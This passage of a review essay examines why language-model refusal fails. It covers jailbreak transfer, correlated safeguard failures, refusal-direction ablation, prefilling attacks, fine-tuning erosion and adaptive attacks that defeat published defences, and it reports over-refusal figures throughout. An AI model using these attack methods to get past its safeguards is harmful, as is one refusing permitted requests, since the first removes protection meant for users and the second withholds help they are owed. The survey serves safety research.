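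If hardening had given Claude Opus 4.5 new weaknesses that other models lack, attacks on those weaknesses should have failed elsewhere. Most of the attacks that beat it seem to have exploited weaknesses it shared with the other models. The 44% at the bottom of the range leaves room for some weaknesses unique to Opus 4.5, but less than it appears to, because many attacks fail on a second attempt even against the model they first beat. The researchers report rerun success on the Claude and GPT models only as 50% or more.

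The way people compete may exaggerate this pattern. Dziemian and colleagues point out that participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another. Someone who practised on weak models before trying Claude Opus 4.5 would naturally end up with attacks that worked on both. A few skilled participants also had a large influence on the results. One person produced all 63 attacks in the largest group of near-identical attacks, which worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

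Neither competition establishes why models share these weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues suspect the cause is the way developers train models to follow instructions, which is similar across companies. Similar safety data would have much the same effect, and HOT could then explain the transfer too. But HOT does not readily explain why the weaknesses that remain in the most robust models are so common in the others.

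### Layers of defence that fail together

The filters and other protections around a model are an example of defence in depth, the practice of stacking safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) shows how much this practice depends on the safeguards failing independently. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time all fail at once in one in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if they always fail together, which is no better than a single safeguard.

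Dung and Mai applied this reasoning to seven techniques for aligning AI systems and seven conditions that could make those techniques fail, such as a sudden jump in an AI's capabilities or a system that only pretends to share human goals. They judged that three techniques are vulnerable to the same five conditions: RLHF, a variant of RLHF in which an AI provides the feedback, and a method in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three start from a pretrained model and rely on a person or an AI to judge its answers. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a system generalizes dangerously from its alignment training. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but not act.

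Dung and Mai argue about catastrophic risk rather than measuring jailbreaks, and they call their analysis exploratory. Some of their ratings are debatable. For example, they rate iterated amplification in their table as free of problems with deception and collusion, but they write in the text that the AIs involved may be prone to both. Their general point still applies to refusal. If developers design every layer against the same expected attacks, an unexpected attack may get through all of them, even if no layer weakens the others.

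Using models from several companies may help less than hoped. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites earlier findings that when models from different companies are both wrong, they usually give the same wrong answer, and that models which share more errors are worse at overseeing each other.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured the overlap for jailbreaks. If two layers let through shares p₁ and p₂ of the same set of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the share that gets past both is

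p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two layers that each let through 10% of attacks would together let through 1% if they failed independently, and 5.5% if the correlation between their failures were 0.5. The second layer would still help in the correlated case, but much less.

One study placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model, and attacked each one separately with 100 harmful requests. The safeguards tended to fail on the same requests. But two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model also tended to succeed on the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards was clearly above that level. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, and this explained 71% of the association between safeguards, excluding pairs that included the guard model (a safety classifier). Two defences can therefore fail on the same requests without having the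 same flaw.

The guard model reduced the attack success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards had no clear effect. It let through 19% of attacks of a second type, which used a thirtieth of the search budget. Its effectiveness evidently depended on the type of attack, but without an earlier version for comparison, there is no evidence that protecting against the first type made it more vulnerable to the second.

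The full stack also refused 83% of harmless requests, while measurements of each safeguard alone would have led Alotaibi and Ahmed to expect 60%. If tolerance for over-refusal is the scarce resource in HOT, these layers used up a great deal of it, and most of them added little protection.

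## How refusal is built inside the network, and what damages it

If HOT applies, refusal should depend on a small, specialized mechanism that a precise intervention can disable, much as one tree in a firebreak can let a fire through. Researchers look for such a mechanism by changing a model's internal activity or its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and measuring how often the model still refuses.

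### One direction among thousands

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers. Each layer reads the list and adds a contribution to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. In a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the list typically has 4,096 numbers, so it marks a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Many properties of a text, such as its topic or tone, correspond to directions in this space. The further the point lies along a property's direction, the more strongly that property is present.

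In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction of this kind for refusal in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. It separated a model's average activity on harmful requests from that on harmless ones. When the researchers erased activity along this direction, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests began to give unsafe answers. When they added activity along it, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

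On another 159 harmful requests, erasing the direction raised the attack success rate from 7.0% to 79.2% for Qwen 7B and from 8.5% to 78.0% for Qwen 72B, so the larger model was no safer. With the direction erased, the rate for Llama 2 7B was 79.9% without a system prompt but only 22.6% with its usual one, which contains safety guidelines. Evidently, something other than that direction could also produce refusals in Llama 2 7B.

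*Minionese* (2026) summarizes two of the later findings that complicate this account. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognizing harm from a direction for refusing. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal direction while the harm-recognition direction stays active.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They included refusals to help with crime or hate speech, to answer incomplete questions, and to attempt tasks a chatbot can't do. Each kind had its own direction, and in Gemma 2 9B the angle between two of them was typically 53 to 66 degrees. Yet pushing the model along any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect, making it refuse more harmful requests and more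 harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model phrased its refusals.

Removing a direction gave less uniform results. In a mixed test, no direction computed from a single kind of refusal overturned more than 14.1% of refusals in Gemma, but one overturned 73.5% in Qwen. A direction computed from all 11 kinds together overturned 87.1% in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama 3 and 81.1% in Gemma. Joad and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of refusal share a core and add specialized features to it. The 2024 account therefore oversimplified the structure of refusal, but it was right that one well-chosen intervention disables most refusals.

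Pretraining may have begun to build this core, which safety training then strengthened. Joad and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues, who found that pretrained models already refuse a substantial share of harmful requests and that refusal directions from chat models also work in pretrained models. This contradicts the common simplified view that models have no tendency to refuse before safety training.

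### The first words of an answer

Refusal also depends heavily on how an answer begins. Qi and colleagues found that a safety-trained model's predictions differ most from those of its pretrained version over the first few tokens, and that the difference then nearly disappears. This pattern, called shallow alignment, leaves models open to prefilling attacks, in which the attacker supplies the opening of a harmful answer and the model continues it.

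Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proved that a common form of safety training should have this result. Suppose a judge scores the harm of each complete answer, and let hₜ be the harm to expect once the first t tokens are known. Training can learn from token t only if the choice of that token changes hₜ. Token t contributes

E[Cov(hₜ, ∇ log P(yₜ))]

to the gradient, the signal that tells training how to adjust the weights. Here P(yₜ) is the probability the model gives to token yₜ after the tokens before it. If the first k tokens already settle how harmful the answer will be, hₜ stays constant from then on, the covariance is zero, and later tokens contribute nothing.

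If a model opens 70% of its answers to a harmful request with a refusal and 30% with agreement, and every agreement leads to a fully harmful answer, the expected harm is 0.3 before the first token. After that token, it is either 0 or 1 and stays there. Training will make the model open with a refusal more often, but will not teach it how to stop once it has agreed.

Shallow alignment looks like HOT in that training puts protection where it reduces expected harm the most. But the objective in Young's proof has no fixed budget of protection. It penalizes every departure from the pretrained model, and changing late positions brings no benefit that would offset the penalty, so they stay as pretraining left them. By this account, training leaves the later words unprotected, but protecting the first words does not weaken them.

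The proof covers training that scores whole answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning supplies a signal at every token. Real answers are also less clear-cut than the example, because a model can open agreeably and then say nothing useful. Later tokens then affect the harm and receive some signal. Young also notes that the result shows where training applies pressure, which is not necessarily where behavior changes.

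Young proposes penalizing the model at every position for failing to return to a refusal. In the simplest case, a penalty of strength β adds β to the log-odds of a refusal at that position. If the pretrained model would return to a refusal 1% of the time, a penalty of strength 4 raises this to about 36%. The penalty also moves the model further from the pretrained model, which could reduce some of its fluency or knowledge.

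In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues offer a more general explanation. They argue that the training signal weakens along any answer, harmful or not, because early tokens influence everything that follows and late tokens influence little. This would apply equally to supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO. To measure the effect, they counted the tokens that a pretrained Llama model favoured more than a safety-trained one did. The count fell from about 45 in the first positions to 35 after the fifteenth in harmful contexts, and from 30 to 25 in harmless ones, so the two models were more alike later in both kinds of answer. Most of the counted tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words.

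Part of that decline may have a simpler cause. In both models, the words already written in an answer narrow what can come next.

Bach and colleagues then made those tokens less likely while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was generating its answers. The success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most scores on general benchmarks moved by less than two percentage points. A version that builds the change into the weights lowered the rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 23.0% to 0.5%, and the success rate of optimized nonsense strings from 51.0% to 0.4%. If early and late tokens shared a fixed amount of protection, strengthening the late ones should have weakened the early ones, but these tests showed no sign of that.

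### Why harmless fine-tuning can erode refusal

People who adapt a model to a new task often find that it refuses less afterwards, even if their data contained nothing harmful. This is puzzling because a network has billions of weights, and training on arithmetic should do little to disturb the ones that matter for refusal. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a geometric argument in four steps.

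1. A small change Δθ in the weights damages refusal by about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, where F (the Fisher information matrix) measures how strongly the model's answers respond to each possible change. A few directions in the space of weights account for nearly all of this sensitivity.
2. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task starts out almost perpendicular to those directions, so at first it does no harm.
3. Fine-tuning follows a curved path, because the direction of fastest improvement changes as the weights change. The initial movement grows in proportion to training time t, while the bend grows with t² and can lead into the sensitive directions.
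4. Damage grows with the square of the movement in those directions, and therefore with t⁴.

Under this law, doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. Refusal would seem unaffected for a while and then appear to collapse suddenly, which is roughly what people who fine-tune models report.

The erosion that Springer and colleagues call "structurally inevitable" is inevitable only if the path bends into the sensitive directions. They could not measure the bend in real models because the calculation takes too much compute. Their experiments confirm the first step, that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, but do not test the fourth-power law.

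The experiments also show that erosion varies with the model and the fine-tuning method. A judge model scored answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B scored 1.24 and LLaMA-3.2-3B scored 1.11. After full fine-tuning on 100 school mathematics problems, Qwen scored 3.42, not far below the 3.98 it reached after training on openly harmful data. LLaMA's score rose only to 1.38, compared with 4.51 after the harmful data. With LoRA, a lighter method that trains a small set of added weights, LLaMA scored 1.10 after the mathematics problems, an exception to Springer and colleagues' statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

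They also measured how far each round of fine-tuning moved the weights in the sensitive directions. This measure separated most of the damaging datasets from the benign ones for full fine-tuning, but not for LoRA.

Developers can limit how much fine-tuning erodes refusal. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) computed the difference in weights between a safety-trained model and its unaligned version, which they call the alignment direction, and penalized fine-tuning that moved the weights off that line. Across training sets with up to 20% harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 21.5% of test requests after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.1% with the penalty. Accuracy on the new task was about the same, at 83.3% and 83.8%. In Springer and colleagues' theory, the sensitive directions shift during training, so a fixed constraint like this would protect refusal only for a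 time.

### Random damage and targeted damage

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, added random changes of increasing size to the weights of four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models kept refusing harmful requests as before until the changes reached a certain size, after which refusal collapsed almost at once. Peng and colleagues called the region of weights where refusal held the "safety basin". General ability, by contrast, declined gradually from the start. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) still builds on the idea that safety is stable within this region and drops abruptly at its edge.

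Deliberate changes do far more damage for their size. Peng and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on only 10 harmful examples broke the safeguards of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Springer and colleagues cite a more direct comparison, a 2024 pruning experiment in which changing a selected 3% of a model's weights caused refusal to collapse, while changing a random 3% had a negligible effect.

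In Llama-2-7B, Yang and colleagues found that safety held up over a wide range of movement along the alignment direction but fell quickly along directions learned from harmful examples. Only some directions perpendicular to the alignment direction can be dangerous, although Yang and colleagues infer that perpendicular movement is dangerous in general. In a space with billions of dimensions, a random direction is almost exactly perpendicular to any given one, and Peng and colleagues found that moderate random changes did no harm.

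Refusal's resistance to random changes and its vulnerability to targeted ones together imply that it depends on a small part of the network that random damage nearly always misses. Suppose 1,000 directions out of a billion are sensitive. A random change then puts about a millionth of its squared length into them, so it has to be about 1,000 times larger than a targeted change to move the model equally far in those directions. The conclusion needs both results, because resistance to random changes alone might mean that refusal is spread evenly through the network and hard to damage anywhere, and vulnerability to targeted changes alone might mean that it is delicate everywhere.

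HOT predicts such a contrast, and self-organized criticality does not. The forest comparison is imperfect, however, because guarding every firebreak protects the forest against leaks, but guarding the sensitive weights is not enough to keep a model safe. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites two studies in which models lost their safety during fine-tuning even though researchers had frozen the safety-critical weights. Changes elsewhere in the network can apparently bypass or override those weights.

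Peng and colleagues also found that prompts that had jailbroken Llama 2 and Vicuna succeeded much less often after slight random changes to the models' weights. These attacks depended on fine details of one network, which fits Chang and colleagues' finding that models trained identically except for the random seed fail on different prompts.

### Training several pathways to refusal

If refusal has a single point of failure, the standard engineering remedy is to add backups. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, call ordinary refusal "fail-open", meaning that the model complies when part of the mechanism fails. All six kinds of jailbreak they compared reduced activity along the main refusal direction, by up to 83%.

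Their training method works in rounds. In each round, they find a direction that the model relies on to refuse, block it along with those from all earlier rounds, and train the model to refuse without them. The training also keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original ones. After 10 rounds, they tested five models on the six jailbreaks and on 50 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

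| Model | Average attack success, before | After | Sensitive harmless requests answered, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 98% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 98% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 94% | 96% |

The average attack success rate across the five models fell to 1.6%, compared with 2.1% to 11.1% for four other defences. The weakest result was on Gemma 2 9B, where one attack still succeeded 21.5% of the time, down from 82%.

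Coalson and Hong report that their models complied with 88.5% of harmless requests, the highest rate among the defences. That figure averages sensitive requests with ordinary ones, which the models almost always answered. On the sensitive requests alone, the average refusal rate rose from 7.6% to 20.4%. Some of the added robustness therefore came with more over-refusal, and tolerance for over-refusal is the resource most likely to be scarce if HOT applies. But Qwen became both safer and slightly less prone to over-refusal, so the trade-off can be avoided.

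Tests inside Llama 3 8B suggest that the backups are real. Blocking all 10 directions raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1%. In a comparison model, Coalson and Hong had blocked only the newest direction in each round, so the model could still use the older ones. That model also learned several directions, but blocking them all raised its attack success rate from 0% to 97%. Having many directions apparently doesn't protect a model enough if they depend on one another. The jailbreaks also weakened different directions in the fully trained model, and none suppressed them all at once.

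This result is consistent with HOT, since Newman and colleagues' cautious forester also gave up a little average yield to avoid the worst fires. But it weakens the idea that concentrated refusal is the best a developer can do with limited resources, because removing a single point of failure lowered general accuracy by only about half a percentage point on average. Ordinary safety training probably leaves refusal without backups because its objective doesn't reward them.

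### A trace that remains under attack

A jailbreak may suppress refusal even when the network still represents the request as harmful. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated where the signal that leads to refusal arises. They paired harmful questions with nearly identical harmless ones, copied parts of the model's internal activity on the harmful question into its processing of the harmless one, and checked whether the model then refused. Across 40 pairs, the effect was strongest in the middle layers, at the tokens just after the harmful word. It was weaker at the end of the prompt, where most earlier research had looked.

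They then trained a small detector on this internal activity, using about 5,500 prompts from which they had removed known jailbreaks. They tested it on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at a setting that wrongly flags 10% of a difficult set of harmless prompts. It flagged at least 98.8% of both prefilling and natural-language attacks, and 85.4% to 96.5% of optimized nonsense strings. Without the detector, Mistral-7B withstood only 3.2% of the natural-language attacks, but Llama-3.1-8B withstood 88.3% of the nonsense strings, slightly more than the detector flagged.

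When an attack adds text after the request, the trace persists because these models process text from left to right, so later tokens cannot alter the activity that earlier ones produced. That doesn't explain why the detector catches natural-language attacks, which rework the whole prompt. Hu and colleagues also tried an attack designed to evade the detector, which still caught it 84.3% of the time. Only 7% of attempts obtained a harmful answer, and the others often failed because the altered prompt no longer made sense. The detector may miss encoded requests that the model cannot decode, because their harmful meaning then leaves no trace in the network.

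Hu and colleagues interpret the trace as an intention to refuse that the attack prevents the model from expressing. It could equally be recognition of a harmful subject, which Zhao and colleagues found to be separate from refusal. The detector was trained on harmful and harmless prompts, so it would work in either case. Recognition seems the safer interpretation, and it matches what Aziz and colleagues found in low-resource languages, where models often registered harm too weakly to refuse. Both under attack and in these languages, the network has much of the information it needs but fails to turn it into a refusal.

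### Whether safety training causes the concentration

Much of this structure is not specific to safety. Arditi and colleagues note that researchers have also traced properties such as truth, humour, sentiment, language and topic to single directions. Springer and colleagues note that neural networks in general are very sensitive to changes along a few directions in their weights and barely affected by changes along the rest. Bach and colleagues found that training's effect also faded over the course of an answer in harmless contexts.

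Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, showed that other trained behaviors can be just as fragile. They built models that passed standard tests of safety, privacy and honesty. After a single training step on harmless data, the models answered harmful requests, revealed information they were supposed to have forgotten, and lied. Bakman and colleagues also proved that no test of a model's answers can rule this out, because two networks can give identical answers to every question and still respond differently to the same update. Because they deliberately trained their models to fail this way, the result shows that such failures are possible but gives little evidence of how often ordinary training produces them.

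In Peng and colleagues' experiments, refusal did differ from general ability in one way, collapsing at a threshold rather than declining gradually. But they counted refusals by looking for typical phrases, which scores each answer as a yes or a no, and a yes-or-no measure can make a gradual weakening look like a sudden drop.

A fairer comparison would fine-tune one model equally on two behaviors, refusing harmful requests and something unrelated to safety, such as answering cooking questions in French. Researchers could then damage the network, both at random and in targeted ways, and see which behavior fails first. If both were equally fragile, the concentration would be a by-product of fine-tuning. If refusal were more fragile, there would be better reason to think that optimizing for safety contributed to its fragility.

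## Whether hardening against known attacks opens new weaknesses

The most direct test of HOT is to harden a model against some attacks and check whether others become more likely to succeed. No team appears to have done this to test HOT, but several have measured the same models before and after hardening. A model of the immune system shows what their results should look like if adapting to familiar threats weakens protection against unfamiliar ones.

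### An immune system that runs out of reserves

*Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence* (Stromberg and Carlson, 2006) uses HOT to explain why people become more vulnerable to new diseases as they age. The body constantly makes naive cells, which are immune cells with random receptors, so almost any germ will fit a few of them. When a germ arrives, the cells that fit it multiply, and some of their descendants remain as memory cells, which respond faster if the germ returns. Stromberg and Carlson measured the loss from an infection as the total amount of the germ during the infection. In one example, the loss fell from 8,860 at the first infection to 1,525 at the second.

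The body keeps the total number of naive and memory cells roughly constant, so each new memory cell takes the place of a naive one. The simulation had 36 possible infections, a few common and most rare, and memory of one gave no protection against another. The expected loss fell until about the 250th of 400 randomly drawn infections, then rose. By the 250th, the body resisted common infections well but was already more vulnerable to many rare ones than it had been at the start. By the 400th, it had almost no naive cells left.

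A smaller example shows why the average loss first falls and then rises. Suppose 100 cells protect against ten diseases. One disease causes 55% of infections, the other nine cause 5% each, and the loss from an infection is 100 divided by the number of cells that fit the disease.

| Stage | Cells for the common disease | Cells for each rare disease | Loss, common | Loss, rare | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
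| Young | 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Adapted | 28 | 8 | 3.6 | 12.5 | 7.6 |
| Overspecialized | 73 | 3 | 1.4 | 33.3 | 15.8 |

The simulated body keeps accumulating memory cells, because they live long and new infections add more, whereas a forester stops adding trees when another one would lower her yield. The standard deviation of the loss grew throughout the simulation, even while the average was improving, so someone who watched only the average would have noticed nothing wrong until after the 250th infection.

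A language model would age in this way only if it had some general ability to refuse unfamiliar harmful requests and hardening against particular attacks used up that ability. Stromberg and Carlson built both the fixed total and the lack of shared protection into their simulation, but neither is certain to hold in a language model.

Most research on jailbreak defences has found attacks that a defence does not cover. HOT predicts that a defence will also make some other attacks more likely to succeed than they would be without it.

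### Defences that fail on attacks they do not cover

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested four defences for Llama-3-8B. Researchers had mostly evaluated such defences with automated, single-message attacks. Li and colleagues used experienced human attackers, who held whole conversations with the defended models. Up to three attackers tried each of 240 harmful requests, and each attacker had at most 30 minutes per request. The table gives the attack success rates.

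| Defence | Best single automated attack | Any of six automated attacks | Human attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.4% |

The figures for automated attacks on CYGNET come from its developers' own tests. Li and colleagues also advise caution in comparing human attacks with automated ones, because the human attackers had more freedom. Even so, a defence that stopped nearly every automated attack could fail against most human ones. The study compared defended models with one another, not with the original Llama, so it does not show whether the defences made conversational attacks easier.

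*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) removed one possible cause of such failures, the difficulty of defining harm, by counting an answer as unsafe only if it contained the word "purple." The researchers asked three models questions that invited the word, and the models avoided it in only 11% to 15% of their answers. After preference training, all three avoided it every time. Optimized strings then made them use it almost every time, so the researchers trained the models on ten of these strings. After that, the models avoided the word every time, even with new strings of the same kind.

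Kim and colleagues then searched for strings that worked against the hardened models. Under these attacks, the models avoided the word "purple" in at most 8.7% of answers. The training did make the search harder. On one model, the search took about 100 steps before any hardening, more than 500 after preference training, and 2,300 after training on the earlier strings. The experiment was unlikely to detect a new weakness, because the original models said "purple" most of the time even without an attack.

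*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections using adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and adjusts to it. The attacks came from automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

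Three of the 12 defences work by training models on known attacks. Against one of these, Meta SecAlign, a fixed set of prompt injections succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues broke another, Circuit Breakers, on every request. Li and colleagues tested the same method under the name RR. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites a similar result by Schwinn and Geisler, who completely broke both released Circuit Breakers models after making three changes to an attack from the original evaluation.

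These results show that the published tests greatly overstated how robust the defences were, but not that the defences made the models weaker. For defences that add protective instructions to the prompt, Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that succeeded with the defence and those that succeeded without it. If the instructions had created new weaknesses, some new type of attack would probably have worked. However, the comparison does not cover how often each type succeeded, or defences that change the model itself.

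Separate safety filters have similar gaps. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that filters such as LlamaGuard stopped as few as 12% of attempts that used jailbreaks absent from their training data. The paper proposes a filter that flags unfamiliar inputs and learns from them. This filter stopped 100% of attempts using the new jailbreaks after a median of two updates, half as many as LlamaGuard needed.

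Updating a filter can also make it worse on familiar data. After the updates, the new filter had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) of 85% on such data, compared with 80% for an updated LlamaGuard. The gap suggests that the loss depends at least partly on how a filter learns.

### Models that got worse

RR and CYGNET are defences from the same developers. CYGNET did better than RR against automated attacks, but people broke it on 70.4% of requests, compared with 51.7% for RR. With 240 requests each, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The results are consistent with a trade-off in which CYGNET's extra protection against automated attacks weakened it against people. But the two systems may differ in other ways, and people who broke CYGNET took longer on average, at 16.5 minutes compared with 13.9 for RR. To show a trade-off, researchers would need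 to add CYGNET's protections to one model in stages and have people attack it at each stage.

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares models before and after hardening. It proposes a new defence and tests it alongside older ones on five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The harmful training examples included plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and one type of optimized string, and the tests added six other types of attack. One of the older defences, fine-tuning with LoRA, made Llama-3.1-8B much worse at rejecting several kinds of attack when it used 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples.

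| Type of harmful prompt | In the training data | Rejected before | Rejected after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written jailbreaks | Yes | 71.9% | 97.9% |
| Plain requests | Yes | 94.5% | 78.3% |
| Optimized strings, one type | Yes | 90.6% | 77.9% |
| Optimized strings, average of five other types | No | 91.7% | 73.3% |
| Automated rewriting | No | 71.5% | 92.7% |

Hardening made this model worse on some attacks, but not in the pattern HOT predicts. The model did worse on two of the three kinds of prompt it had trained on and better on one it had never seen. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 53% to 23%, about what guessing would achieve with four options. The training seems to have damaged the network broadly, including its ability to refuse.

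The damage was even clearer in OpenChat-3.5, another of the five models. After LoRA training with 120 examples, it refused 97% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, but its rejection rate for plain harmful requests fell from 69% to 25%. Redistributing a limited amount of caution would not produce this result.

Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network caused a different problem, because it made the model safer mainly by making it refuse nearly everything. On Llama-3.1-8B with 30 examples, it raised the average rejection rate across all nine kinds of harmful prompt from 87.5% to 98.7%. But over-refusal rose from 7.6% to 98.8%, and the share of ordinary harmless requests that got a helpful answer fell from 99.4% to 4.4%. Like Jin and colleagues' experiment, this one did not hold over-refusal fixed, so the result shows a loss of usefulness but not a trade-off between hazards.

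*Safety Paradox* (Hoang, Le and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence most favourable to HOT. It found that better recognition of harm went with greater vulnerability to one class of attack, both across 30 open models, with a correlation of 0.80, and in a training experiment on four models. The training experiment matters more, because newer and larger models differ from older ones in many ways besides their ability to recognize harm.

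In Hoang and colleagues' experiment, training models to recognize harm better made them more vulnerable, but a shortage of resources is not the obvious cause. The experiment did not train models to refuse more, so it does not show that ordinary refusal training has the same effect. Stromberg and Carlson describe a closer parallel in the immune system, which leaves the body weak against rare diseases and also gives some diseases a chance to hijack the system itself. They could not do this if the body had no immune system. Both weaknesses count as "robust yet fragile" behavior in HOT, but only the first comes from dividing a fixed budget.

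### Hardening that carried over to new attacks

Obidov and colleagues' own defence gave the opposite result from LoRA. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and, for each prompt, turns the output of selected attention heads up or down. These heads are the components that carry information from one token to another. A short training run determines which heads to adjust and by how much. By default, the defence adjusts a fifth of the heads.

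In one experiment, the training data contained only 15 plain harmful requests and 15 harmless ones, with no jailbreaks. The defended models then rejected an average of 96.4% of harmful prompts across plain requests and eight kinds of attack. The average was still about 96% without the plain requests, which resemble the training data. Rejection rates rose for all nine kinds of prompt on all five models, so none of the 45 comparisons showed a new weakness. The lowest rate with the defense was 84.7%, for automated rewriting on DeepSeek-7B, up from 37.9% for the original model.

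Usefulness fell only slightly. Average over-refusal rose from 8.6% to 10.3%, and the models gave helpful answers to 98.5% of ordinary harmless requests. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model has a fixed total amount of protection, unless the slight increase in over-refusal was enough to offset gains of up to 63 percentage points.

A limit on the network's capacity doesn't fit the results well either. With 30 training examples drawn from three kinds of harmful prompt, a defence that could adjust every attention head had an average rejection rate of 92.3%, compared with 96.6% for one restricted to a fifth of the heads. If refusal were short of capacity, adjusting every head should have worked better. It probably let the defence overfit its few examples.

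The training used refusals that each model already produced, so the defence may have strengthened a general mechanism instead of teaching a separate response to each attack. That would explain why it carried over so well. It would also leave an attacker with only one mechanism to defeat, although Coalson and Hong's work on backup pathways suggests that developers can reduce that risk.

The researchers also tried two automated adaptive attacks against models hardened only with plain requests. The hardened models rejected 85% of the attempts, compared with 59% for the undefended versions, and every model resisted both attacks better after hardening. The attacks still succeeded against DeepSeek-7B more than a quarter of the time. Human attackers or a larger search might well succeed more often, as they did against the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

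*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) builds on consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to a disguised harmful request as it would to the plain version. Earlier methods collect the model's refusals of plain requests and train it to repeat them when the requests are disguised. Han and colleagues suspected that this teaches the model to memorize particular answers, so they trained it on answers it generated during training instead.

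Their method uses two copies of the model. The student sees the disguised request x̃ and writes an answer, while a frozen teacher sees the plain request x. For each token yₜ of the student's answer, training reduces the difference

log P_student(yₜ | x̃, earlier tokens) − log P_teacher(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

The teacher would refuse the plain request, so if the student begins to comply, the teacher assigns a very low probability to the student's words. The difference between the two models' probabilities is then large, and training pushes the student away from those words. The student writes new answers at each step, so the corrections apply to its current mistakes.

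The researchers trained three models on disguised versions of 100 harmful requests and tested them on 100 others. An existing set of jailbreaks succeeded 32% to 38% of the time before training and at most 1% afterwards. They then trained a separate attacker model against each hardened model. The attacker succeeded on about 97% of requests against the original models and on almost none against the hardened ones. Against two Qwen3 models with the older form of consistency training, it succeeded on about 12% and 4%.

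The older method also did far more damage to the models' other abilities. It reduced gpt-oss-20b's accuracy to single digits on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, and made it refuse many more harmless requests. The new method preserved much more of its ability. As with LoRA, the harm depended heavily on the training method, so hardening does not always cause this much.

Han and colleagues tested new requests and a stronger attacker, but both the training and the attacks used disguises written in ordinary language. The results are therefore weak evidence about wholly different kinds of attack, such as optimized strings. The results do rule out a simple version of HOT in which training on one set of jailbreaks leaves a model unable to resist adapted versions of them.

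### Larger models and altered attacks

How much protection carries over to a new attack seems to depend partly on the model's size and on how different the attack is from known ones. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as detecting spam. Classification is simpler than refusal, but it let them compare very small models with much larger ones.

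Size alone did not make models reliably robust. On the spam task, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. The researchers then trained the models in rounds, each time finding new attacks on the current version and mixing them with ordinary examples. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. Performance on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved.

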